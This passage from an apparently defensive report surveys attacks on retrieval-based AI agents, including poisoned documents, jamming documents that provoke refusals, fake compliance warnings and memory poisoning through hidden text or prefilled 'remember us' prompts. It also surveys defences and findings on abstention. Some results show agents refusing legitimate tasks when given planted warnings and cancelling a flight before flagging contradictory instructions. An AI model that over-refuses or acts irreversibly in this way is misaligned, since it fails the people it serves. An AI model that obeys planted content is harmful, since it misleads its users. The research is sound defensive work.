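1. Remove the m lowest-ranked honest documents, because the planted ones would push them out.
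2. Count the votes from the honest documents that remain.
3. Check that the correct answer leads the runner-up by more than m votes.

The third step also covers honest documents that are mistaken, since their votes may go to the answer the attacker wants.

The certificate assumes that the attacker inserts at most m documents, and it is possible only if the useful honest documents outnumber the planted ones. Honest but irrelevant documents don't count. If six of ten documents don't mention revenue and two of the other four are planted, the result is a tie.

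A company can't obtain a certificate for a live question, because computing one requires the correct answer and an untampered set of documents. Researchers therefore use certificates to evaluate the method on benchmarks.

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of several collections, with ten documents per question, of which up to one could be planted. They could certify 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26 to 38% of short-answer questions. These figures are minimums, and in one setting with a 38% certified rate, the system answered 72% of questions correctly under two real attacks. Across the short-answer tests, those attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with as much as 97% without the defence. When up to five of the ten documents could be planted, the certified rate was zero, as the inequality predicts.

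RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It also works poorly when no single document has the answer, for example when each store's revenue is in a separate file. Letting the model read documents in groups of three restored some of the lost accuracy, but ten documents then produce only four votes, and one planted document can corrupt its whole group.

Giving some documents more weight can improve on equal votes. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for a majority of documents that are consistent with one another, and favours those with a higher search rank or reliability score, on the grounds that attackers can corrupt low-ranked documents more easily. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. The poisoning attacks described earlier support their caution, since many planted documents reached the top of the results. Weighting documents by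 a reliability score that the operator assigns is safer, because an attacker can't raise the score by rewording a document.

### Filtering out documents that disagree

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) uses the majority to choose documents before the model answers. A second model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the software records how each document changes that model's internal state. The software then subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the topic the documents share, from each document's change. This leaves a list of numbers for each document, zᵢ, that should reflect the document's position on the question.

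The software then finds the geometric median of these lists, which is the point c with the smallest total distance to all of them:

c = the x that minimises |z₁ − x| + |z₂ − x| + … + |zₖ − x|

RAGSentinel scores each document by its distance from the geometric median and from its nearest neighbours. The geometric median stays near the majority even when a few extreme values would shift an average a long way. RAGSentinel keeps at most half of the documents, rounded up, and passes only those to the answering model.

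RAGSentinel's theorem guarantees that, out of ten documents, the system will keep exactly five and that none of them will be planted. It requires three conditions:

- Fewer than half of the documents are planted.
- The honest documents cluster together in the second model's internal state.
- Every planted document is far enough from every honest one, relative to how spread out the honest ones are.

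The guarantee covers only the choice of documents, so the answer can still be wrong. Five honest documents can be outdated or irrelevant, and the model can misread them. An operator also can't check the last two conditions without already knowing which documents are planted. Quan and colleagues don't claim that every false document will stand out. A copy of the real sales summary with only the store's name changed would be a demanding test, but none of their three main attacks works that way.

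When one document in ten was planted, those attacks succeeded 3 to 11% of the time against RAGSentinel and 24 to 65% with no defence. RAGSentinel also lowered accuracy when nobody was attacking, by 7 to 15 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by at most 5 for Mistral 7B.

A method can give the attacker's answer less often than another method and still be correct less often. When PoisonedRAG attacked the Llama model on Natural Questions, RAGSentinel gave the attacker's answer 3% of the time and the correct answer 68% of the time. TrustRAG, the clustering defence described earlier, gave the attacker's answer 9% of the time and the correct answer 80% of the time.

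All these methods fail once the attacker has a majority. As the number of planted documents approached five in ten, RAGSentinel gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. Majority methods can also reject the truth when nobody is lying. For example, if nine old reports name last year's best store and one new report names this year's, these methods can reject the new report as an outlier.

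### When several sources are really one

Both certificates count documents, but documents are separate votes only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three sources has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 2.8%. If two of the sources copied the third, the chance that all three are wrong is 10%, so the copies don't reduce the chance of error.

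When several sites copy the same false report, it can outnumber the accurate ones. Suppose seven news sites report on a supplier. Four republish the same agency story, and the other three each have their own source. If an attacker deceives the agency, an agent that counts sites will find four supporting the false story and three against it. If the agent counts each original source once, it will find one supporting the story and three against it.

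A shared database is worse because it can make every source wrong in the same way. If the company's seven internal reports all draw on one sales table, a swapped label in that table makes all seven support Store A. The reports count as only one source, and that source is corrupted, so n = 1, m = 1, and the inequality fails. Repeating a query to the same corrupted source fails for the same reason.

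Grouping sources by origin is difficult because honest sites often copy without credit and an attacker can reword each copy. The agent will sometimes combine two independent sources and lose one vote. But an attacker whose copies go undetected can add any number of extra votes, so it makes sense to lean towards combining sources when their independence is in doubt.

The wording of a search can also make sources seem to agree more than they do. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) found that when a question contains a false premise, standard retrieval favours documents that repeat it, creating an "echo chamber". An agent that searches for "why did the supplier's heaters catch fire" will tend to find pages written on the assumption that there was a fire, even if nobody coordinated those pages. Searching for the supplier's safety record is more neutral.

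### How much a ready-made check helps

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, October 2025) argues that agents need automated fact-checking as a security measure. The title refers to documents that mislead an agent without giving it commands. Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios with the help of a language model, ten each about charities, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each, a model helping a user with a task had found a misleading document, such as one promoting a trading service with advertised returns of 8 to 12% a month. The model had to say whether it would pass the information on to the user.

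The 19 models relayed 88.6% of the documents on average, according to the paper. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, relaying 61.7%. The models relayed nearly all the fake charities. People often donate soon after a disaster, when reliable sources may not yet have written about a new charity.

Schlichtkrull then added a sentence refuting the document, a warning about its source, or both. The averages below come from the paper's figures for each model, so the first is slightly lower than 88.6%.

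| What the model received | Documents passed on, range across models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Document only | 61.7–98.3% | 87.7% |
| Document and refutation | 3.3–76.7% | 39.0% |
| Document and source warning | 0–50.0% | 15.0% |
| Document and both checks | 0–31.7% | 4.7% |

These results show that models can use a good check, but not that they can produce one. The researcher wrote the refutations and warnings and placed them in the prompt, so the models never had to search for evidence or decide which source to believe. In real use, an attacker could also plant a false refutation of a true document, and the models' readiness to accept a check would then mislead them.

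All 60 scenarios were attacks, and the paper reports no test with honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored a perfect 0%. Several models did reach 0% with both checks, but the experiment can't show whether they were judging the evidence or rejecting any document that came with a warning. A fair test would include true documents, some with mistaken refutations, and count how many the models wrongly withheld.

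General advice to be sceptical helped much less than evidence did. The official instructions for the Grok chatbot tell it not to trust sources blindly. With those instructions, Grok 3 passed on 65.0% of the documents, compared with 70.0% when Schlichtkrull removed only the lines about scepticism.

### How accurate automated fact-checking is

Schlichtkrull, citing a 2024 contest, acknowledges that the best fact-checking systems correctly verified only 60 to 65% of real-world claims. The contest used AVeriTeC, the collection of fact-checkers' claims also used in the Potemkin tests. Systems must label each claim as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or lacking enough evidence.

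Newer systems do better on this collection. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide when to search, open a page or stop, and compared it with GPT-5.4 using its own web search. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) built SkillCheck, which gives a model step-by-step guidance based on the rules that the news agency AFP publishes for its fact-checkers.

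| System | Accuracy on AVeriTeC | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 77.0% | 65.0% on average over six collections, including AVeriTeC |
| OpenFC | 75.4% | 70.4% on average over the same six |
| SkillCheck with its best model | 76.9% | 62.9% on more recent claims, searching the open web |

The current figure is therefore about 77% on the best-known test and lower on most others. SkillCheck scored 76.9% by searching a prepared set of documents that included the evidence it needed. OpenFC was trained on claims from three of the six collections. On the other three, it and GPT-5.4 both averaged about 56 to 57%. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage over OpenFC, because the researchers blocked fact-checking sites for OpenFC but not for GPT-5.4's own search.

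Accuracy on AVeriTeC is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of the claims are false. In its training set, a program that called every claim false would be right 57% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored only 48.5% on macro-F1, which weights the four verdicts equally. This suggests that it often misjudged the rarer verdicts. Those include the verdicts for conflicting and insufficient evidence, which an agent needs to express uncertainty.

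Some contests count a verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence for it (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The winner of the 2025 AVeriTeC contest scored 33% on this measure, according to *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). The rules limited systems to one minute per claim and modest hardware, so systems could probably have scored higher without those limits. The winning score in a 2026 contest on claims that combine text and images was about 55%, according to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

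Finding evidence is the main difficulty in checking claims. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on four collections of claims. Systems were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with evidence chosen by people than with evidence they had retrieved themselves. On social media claims about the climate, language models were less accurate with retrieved evidence than with none. The best system on one collection could do badly on another, so an operator should test a checker on the kind of claim the agent will encounter.

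To estimate roughly how much these errors matter, suppose a checker supplies a good refutation and source warning for 77% of false documents and nothing for the rest. If models responded as they did in Schlichtkrull's experiment, they would pass on about 24% of the false documents, compared with 4.7% when every false document came with a ready-made check. The real figure could be higher, because a faulty checker may also confirm a false claim.

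Human experts make mistakes too. In *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026), specialists with PhD-level knowledge working unaided judged claims from AI-written research reports with 60.8% accuracy. The study then let AI checkers challenge verdicts by submitting evidence, and experts ruled on each dispute. After four rounds, accuracy reached 90.9%. People may therefore be more useful for settling a well-documented disagreement than for checking every claim from scratch.

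### A procedure for checking a claim

Schlichtkrull proposes five steps based on the work of human fact-checkers. Suppose the company's agent is choosing a heater supplier and reads that one supplier's products have caused fires.

1. **Choose claims by their stakes.** The fire claim could change a large order and affect customers' safety, so it deserves a check. The year the supplier was founded probably doesn't. Checking everything would be slow and costly, and it would give an imperfect checker more chances to reject something true. With GPT-4o, SkillCheck's guidance raised the cost of checking one claim from about 1 cent to 7 cents.

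2. **Look for independent evidence.** The agent should search in neutral terms, trace each report to its origin and look for evidence on both sides. A safety regulator's recall list would be better evidence than five more articles based on the same post. Existing fact-checks are also useful, because false claims often return. The evidence has to support the claim itself and not just its background. In one of SkillCheck's test cases, a system without the guidance accepted an invented remark by a US judge about not needing notes, because it had confirmed that the judge used none.

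3. **Assess the source.** The agent should find out who published the claim, whether they have been reliable before and what they might gain. A rival supplier has an obvious motive to invent a fire. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, source warnings reduced the spread of false documents more than refutations did. A bad reputation doesn't make a claim false, however, so this step should affect how much evidence the agent requires.

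4. **Decide, using a standard of proof that suits the decision.** Demanding exact confirmation of everything can make an agent reject the truth. SkillCheck refused to confirm that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas because it couldn't find statistics for the right year, although it had found a later estimate of 53.52%. That is close enough for a general summary but perhaps not for a calculation that depends on the exact share. For the heaters, the company might pause an order on fairly weak evidence of a fire but require much stronger evidence before dropping the supplier for good.

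5. **Report disagreement.** The agent should tell the user which sources conflict, where each one got its information and which of them didn't answer. "Three sites report a fire, all citing one anonymous post, and the regulator's recall list was unavailable" is more useful than "sources disagree", because it tells a person what to check next. It also reveals that the best source was silent, which may be part of the attack. If the sources remain split, the agent has to decide whether to answer at all, which the next section covers.

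## Deciding when an agent should decline to answer

If sources still disagree after an agent has checked them, the agent can abstain. Abstaining prevents a false belief but leaves the user without an answer, which may be what an attacker aiming for capability denial wants.

Like the drift rate, the attack success rate can hide this drawback, because it counts a refusal as a failed attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis on a system that answers questions about building rules, gives an example. Used alone, a defence that kept planted documents out of the search results let 2.3% of attacks succeed. With every defence switched on, no attack succeeded, but the system answered only 20% of queries. It got 16.7% of the attacked questions right, compared with 85.7% for the single defence.

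### The abstention threshold

Whether an agent should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on what each result is worth. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. A right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L, and declining costs A. On average, answering is worth pG − (1 − p)L and declining is worth −A, so the agent should answer when

pG − (1 − p)L > −A

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(G + L) > L − A, or

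p > (L − A) / (G + L)

Suppose the retail company will ship extra stock to whichever store the agent names. A right answer gains the company 10, a wrong one loses it 90, and declining loses it 5 because someone has to look up the figure. The confidence threshold for answering is (90 − 5) / (10 + 90), or 0.85. If declining would instead lose 40 because the company would miss a delivery that leaves in ten minutes, the threshold falls to 0.50. If declining loses as much as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the agent should always give its best guess.

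### How an attacker can exploit the threshold

An attacker can exploit either setting. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of Store B and Store A is the only alternative, so the odds are nine to one in favour of Store B. A planted document multiplies the odds in favour of Store A by some factor, and the table shows how large that factor has to be.

| Threshold | To make the agent decline | To make it name Store A |
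|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | More than 1.6 | More than 51 |
| 0.50 | Only an exact tie works | More than 9 |

With an answer threshold of 0.85, an attacker needs overwhelming evidence to plant a false answer, but a weak piece of evidence is enough to stop the agent from answering. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 means the attacker can hardly ever stop the agent from answering, but it makes planting a false answer much easier.

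The attacker can also move the threshold. A fake deadline makes declining look worse, which lowers the threshold and makes the agent more likely to give a false answer. A fake warning makes mistakes look worse, which raises the threshold. If the agent believes that a wrong answer would mean a loss of 990, the threshold rises to 0.985, and the agent will decline even when it is 95% sure of Store B. An operator can prevent this by fixing G, L and A for each kind of task in software, where nothing the agent reads can change them.

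### Documents that jam a retrieval system

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) shows that one planted document can make a retrieval system refuse a question it could otherwise answer, an attack the paper calls jamming. A business owner might use jamming to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries. A refusal attracts less suspicion than a wrong answer, because models often refuse and a refusal contains no claim to check.

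The researchers considered only questions that the system answered before they planted the document, and counted a question as jammed if the system no longer answered it afterwards. A program wrote each document by repeatedly changing its words and keeping the changes that brought the system's reply closer to a refusal. These documents jammed 28 to 73% of questions on six small models, even though the system normally retrieved four legitimate documents alongside the planted one.

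Attack documents written for the small models jammed only 0 to 13% of questions on larger ones such as GPT-4o. Their text was also close to gibberish, so a perplexity filter could easily detect it.

Later attacks have largely overcome both problems. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fluent documents that link the subject of a question to an invented risk, such as a court order protecting someone's identity. The documents contain no command, and the model refuses because of its own safety training. Models from different developers tend to refuse for similar reasons, so the researchers could develop a document on one model and use it against another they had never queried.

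With one such document per question, the newer attack made GPT-5.2 refuse 68.5 to 94.5% of questions, depending on the collection, compared with 20 to 25% for the 2024 attack. When a prompt injection filter screened new documents, the newer attack still succeeded 68 to 76% of the time, while the 2024 attack succeeded less than 7% of the time. The newer attack failed mostly when the retriever didn't fetch the document. Judging by Li and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.2 refused more than nine times in ten when it received the document.

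An attack can jam a system without making it refuse openly. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted documents that invented a disagreement between sources, which led the model to give a fluent answer with little useful content. Without the attack, the system said the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place in Bass Lake, California. Under attack, it mentioned Bass Lake alongside two other lakes, described the records as inconsistent and advised the user to consult several sources.

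In the main tests on three older models, 80 to 98% of answers became vague in this way and at most about 15% became outright refusals, so an operator who counts only refusals would miss most of these failures. Documents written for the smallest Llama model also worked on 67% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Making the model verify its answer in steps reduced the rate on Natural Questions from 91% to 62%.

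### When caution helps the attacker

Telling an agent to be careful can make it easier for an attacker to stop it from completing tasks. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) added a fake compliance warning, labelled as coming from an unverified source, to 51 tasks that agents should have completed. The table shows how often an agent completed a task without the warning but failed the same task with it.

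| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest model to stop under ordinary instructions and the easiest under cautious ones. It completed 96% of attack-free tasks under both sets of instructions, so testing it only on those tasks would not have revealed the problem.

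Xiao then told the agents that before abstaining because of a warning from an unverified source, they had to look for confirmation in official records or in the content itself. On 15 document tasks with the fake warning, this raised completion from 13–33% under the cautious instructions to 73–100%. On 16 publishing tasks, it raised GPT-5.4's completion only from 31% to 38%.

The method depends on the official records being accurate. When Xiao forged the label showing where the warning came from, agents in the document tests usually still found that the records didn't support the warning. When the records changed to show a hold, the agents declined 93 to 100% of the time. Declining was correct given those records, but it means an attacker who could alter them could stop the work. Xiao also supplied the source labels, so the experiment doesn't show how a real system would authenticate them.

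### When planted evidence makes the agent confident

The threshold formula needs the true probability of being right, but the agent has only its own estimate. Planted evidence can both change the answer and raise the estimate. If the swapped label makes the agent 95% sure of Store A, the agent will pass both thresholds above. It expects to gain 5 on average by answering, but the company loses 90.

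A small study suggests that false evidence makes wrong answers sound more certain. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, put 100 questions to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B and rated the confidence of their answers by hand from 0 to 2. Wrong answers based on three false passages scored about 1.6 points higher than wrong answers based on genuine ones. The study counted an answer as wrong whenever it failed to state the correct fact, so hedged replies to the genuine passages may have exaggerated the difference.

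Stated confidence is unreliable even without an attack. *NOVA* (2026) tested four models that answered from retrieved text and found an average gap of more than 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. With a gap that large, a model might report 90% confidence and be right half the time. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) attributes some of this overconfidence to search tools. A program that fails usually returns an error, but a web search nearly always returns something, and the agent treats a completed search as if it had found good evidence.

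A model's confidence still provides some information. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) found that answers with higher stated confidence were more likely to be right, although the confidence figures were inaccurate. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) found that the probabilities models assigned to their words showed more uncertainty when an attack had succeeded. These signals can help an operator choose which answers to check, but they shouldn't be used directly as p in the formula. A safer estimate of p is how often past answers based on similar evidence were right, including answers from tests under attack. An answer based on one unauthenticated page would then get a low p, even if the model sounded sure.

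### How well models abstain

Models often misjudge when to abstain, even when nobody is attacking them. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes acting right in one and wrong in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 17 models, handling both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, averaging 28%. Being good at completing tasks did not make a model better at abstaining. When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen it in 74% of the failures.

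Earlier tests found similar problems. In *RefusalBench* (2025), leading models given several documents to read correctly decided whether to refuse in less than half of cases. Some were overconfident and others too cautious. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were no better at abstaining.

Models recognise missing evidence much more easily than false evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models that were told to abstain if they didn't have enough information. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 3% of questions. When one passage contained a false answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the falsehood. The instruction only covers insufficient evidence, and a fluent false passage appears sufficient. Comparing each answer with what the model remembered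 cut the rate to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers.

The wording of a conversation can also change how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier answer reduced a Gemma model's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points when the evidence was neutral, and a user who insisted on a claim raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41.3 points. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) asked models to judge pain from transcripts that contained no useful information. The weakest model abstained 91% of the time with explicit permission to abstain and 58% without it, while the rates of six other models barely changed.

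Software can read the model's internal activity instead of relying on instructions. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used this method to classify retrieved evidence as sufficient, insufficient or contradictory, and reduced false answers by up to 75% compared with the best prompt. Separating insufficient from contradictory evidence is useful because the agent needs to search again in the first case and decide which source to trust in the second. A single false passage could still be classified as sufficient if nothing contradicts it.

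### Choices between answering and refusing

**A qualified answer** suits a user who can weigh the evidence before acting. It should give the best-supported answer, the reason for doubt and its source, for example, "The sales records name Store B, but an unverified note names Store A." The vague answers in Zhang and colleagues' attack gave users no good way to choose between the alternatives. A qualified answer is a poor choice when another program will act on the result, because that program may read only the store's name.

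**A reversible action** suits an urgent task when the company can take a step that it can undo cheaply. For example, it could reserve the stock for Store B without shipping it. Suppose a correct reservation gains 6 and a wrong one loses 15, with the other values as in the first example. Reserving is then better than declining when p is above 0.48, and shipping is better than reserving only when p is above 0.95. An attacker who lowers the agent's confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 no longer stops the work, because the agent reserves the stock at either level. An attacker who plants a false answer also does less damage, unless the agent becomes almost certain of it.

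The company must be sure it can undo the step. In Liu and colleagues' tests, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The researchers distinguish between tools that look up information, tools that verify it and tools that change something. An operator could use the same division to block any change until the relevant checks have finished. Reservations also need an expiry time and a limit on their number, or an attacker could tie up all the stock with false ones.

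**Consulting another source** is the best choice when that source is independent, can answer in time and could change the decision. It works particularly well against fake warnings, because a single check of an official record may show whether the warning is real. Like the slow checks discussed earlier, it needs a time limit and a fallback.

The agent should pass the question to a person when the action is irreversible, the stakes are high and the available sources can't settle the conflict. Doing so changes the value of declining. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that the result then depends on the whole system, including whoever decides next. Suppose a right answer is worth 10, a wrong one loses 90, and review subtracts 5. If an employee is right 98% of the time, passing the question on is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 − 5, or 3. The agent should then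 answer by itself only when p, its probability of being right, is above 0.93.

If the employee sees only the same planted documents and is right 60% of the time, passing the question on is worth −35, which is much worse than declining. The employee therefore needs the original records as well as the agent's summary. An attacker can also create more conflicts than the staff can review, so they should review the most consequential cases first.

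**A plain refusal** is appropriate when a wrong answer would have serious consequences and none of these options is available in time. The agent should state what evidence is missing or which document made it stop. If the agent used to answer the question, the operator can rerun it several times, leaving out a different retrieved document each time. If the answer returns when a document is left out, that document may be a jamming attack or a genuine warning, and someone should check it against the official records.

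## Finding and removing a false belief

A false belief can survive a restart, and the jobs that used it don't show up as failures. By the time someone notices the error, it may also have reached summaries, finished reports and other agents. An outage is easier to recover from because it ends when service returns, and the operator can find the failed jobs in the log and run them again.

### How a claim read once becomes a memory

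Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide an agent's long-term memory into facts, records of past tasks and reusable procedures. They identify four occasions on which an agent writes to it:

- It obeys an explicit request to remember something.
- It follows a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant.
- It condenses a long history into a summary, because the context is full or the session is ending.
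- It turns a completed task into a procedure for next time.

Agents typically save the new entry without checking it, and current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from. Summaries make sources even harder to track because the model condenses a stranger's web page together with the user's words. For example, a summary can shorten "A website claims that Alder is the approved supplier" to "Alder is the approved supplier".

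TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) describes a memory poisoning scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption, where hidden text names ABC Travel Support as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a fact and recommends the company when the user's flight is cancelled a month later. A threat analyst quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) contrasts memory poisoning with ordinary prompt injection, whose effect typically disappears when the conversation ends.

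### What the experiments found

The Forcepoint scenario is invented, but researchers have tested each stage of it. TechRadar cites MINJA, a 2025 attack that plants records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries. It reportedly planted them more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's aim more than 70%, though under idealised conditions.

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. They put false or malicious material in content such as web pages, emails and files, checked whether the agent saved it, and then asked a related question in a new session. OpenClaw saved the material in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Saved material influenced the later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw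 and 43% for HERMES.

The difference comes mostly from how the agents use memory. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to run a search. For fabricated facts that contained no command, the purest form of belief manipulation in the study, the same calculation gives 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES. The best of four prompt injection detectors caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of the attacks without such patterns.

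In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models with documents that tell an assistant to save a false memory about its user. When the model controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64%. Across six models, the whole attack succeeded 41 to 74% of the time when the later conversation was on a related topic, and at most 1% when it wasn't. When the memories were meant to change an agent's actions, the attack succeeded 3 to 66% of the time on related topics.

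The researchers also tested live products with some of the attacks that had succeeded in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This shows that live products are vulnerable, but it isn't an overall success rate, because the test used only attacks that had already worked. Optimised instructions not to save memories from outside content cut the attack success rate for Kimi K2.6 to 6%, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it to 65%.

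### How long a planted memory lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a single instruction in one tool result in the first session, then tracked it through many later sessions as the agent did ordinary tasks. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, after a second model tuned the planted text to each system.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once | Recalls that included a copy |
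|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44% | 71% | 63% |
| Letta | 46% | 51% | 54% |
| Memora | 30% | 67% | 52% |
| Mem0 | 21% | 40% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 9% | 30% | 37% |

The last column matters most for recovery. When an agent recalls and follows a planted instruction, it may save a record of what it did that also contains the instruction. In A-MEM, 63% of the recalls included at least one such copy, and 13% included only copies. Deleting the original entry would have left all of those copies in place.

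In a separate test with up to 60 sessions, Letta still followed the instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. But these agents started with empty memories. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, Letta never followed the instruction in a later task. Memora followed it in only 5% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of the runs. An established memory therefore makes a planted entry less effective but doesn't reliably stop it from working.

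### Attacks seen in use

The best evidence of real attempts comes from advertising. In a February report, Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the requests came from real businesses, not criminal groups. Free tools make the buttons easy to add. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and could no longer reproduce several behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot. Its story of a finance chief who signs a bad contract is hypothetical. The report shows that companies are trying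 to plant recommendations, but it gives no figure for how many requests changed an assistant's memory.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Tracing a false belief usually starts when somebody notices a wrong answer. If the agent's log records every document, tool result and memory behind each answer, the investigator has a short list of possible sources. Without that record, the source could be anywhere in a collection of millions of documents.

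*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a tool that needs only the question, the wrong answer (for example, Store A) and access to the collection.

1. RAGOrigin ranks the documents by their similarity to the question and divides them into small groups, starting from the top.
2. It has a model answer the question from each group in turn. It stops when at least half of the groups tried so far have failed to produce "Store A", which usually leaves a few dozen suspects.
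3. It gives each suspect three scores: its similarity to the question, how well it helps a model predict the question's wording, and how likely it makes the answer "Store A". After putting the three on a common scale, it averages them.
4. It splits the suspects into two clusters by their average score and labels the higher-scoring cluster as planted.

In the main tests, across nine attacks and five collections, RAGOrigin missed at most 1% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the legitimate ones. Removing the texts it flagged cut the attack success rate from 69–100% to at most 1%. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per question on a powerful server.

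RAGOrigin can also trace the source of a refusal. Four of the nine attacks aimed to make the system refuse to answer, and RAGOrigin neutralised all four. An earlier tracing tool, RAGForensics, handled false answers well but still let the refusal attacks succeed 55 to 97% of the time.

These results assume that a user has honestly reported a wrong answer and that a planted text caused it. If the model made the mistake on its own, splitting the suspected documents into two clusters will still label some legitimate ones as planted. RAGOrigin also searches only a document collection, so it wouldn't find an altered tool result.

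Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for the planted answer before anyone has reported a problem. For each token xᵢ in a retrieved document, they calculate

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | document)‖

where y is a stock phrase, "Yes, the answer is:", and the gradient ∇ measures how much a small change to that token would change the phrase's probability. The method collects influential words that recur across several documents. It then repeats the calculation with each of those words in place of the stock phrase, and raises an alert if influential words still recur.

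With a balanced setting, the method detected 88% of attacks on average and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. With a more sensitive setting, it also identified the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on two collections and over 70% on a third. An investigator can then search memories and reports for that answer, such as "Store A".

As with document filters, most alerts would be false when attacks are rare. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, there would be about 150 false alerts for each real one. Genuine documents that agree with each other can also trigger an alert. In a small test with at least three genuine documents supporting the right answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. The method isn't designed to catch a single planted document, and it requires access to the model's internals. Chen and colleagues recommend it only as a first screen.

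### Truth maintenance

Finding the source of a false belief doesn't show which later conclusions depended on it. Truth maintenance, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979, records the reasons for each belief. If a reason fails, the software withdraws any belief that no longer has support. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PACMI* that Johan de Kleer's 1986 version lists every set of assumptions that would be enough to support a belief. After a source is withdrawn, a belief stands if at least one of its sets doesn't contain that source.

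Suppose the retail company's agent reads a false record that Alder Heating's products have passed a safety inspection. Over the next month, it approves Alder as a supplier, orders 500 heaters because Alder is approved and cheap, and pays Alder's invoice for some fans. The company pays an invoice if the supplier is approved or if an employee has signed for the delivery, and here both are true.

| Decision | Records that support it | After withdrawing the inspection record |
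|---|---|---|
| Approve Alder | {inspection} | Falls |
| Order 500 heaters | {inspection, price quote} | Falls |
| Pay for the fans | {inspection, invoice} or {delivery note, invoice} | Stands |

A search for "Alder" would have flagged all three decisions, including the sound one. It would also have missed a decision that never mentioned Alder, such as advertising the heaters. Following the recorded reasons avoids both mistakes.

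Withdrawing the inspection record removes the company's reason to think the heaters are safe, but it doesn't show that they are dangerous, so someone must find out. The order also still stands, and the company may need to cancel it or return the heaters.

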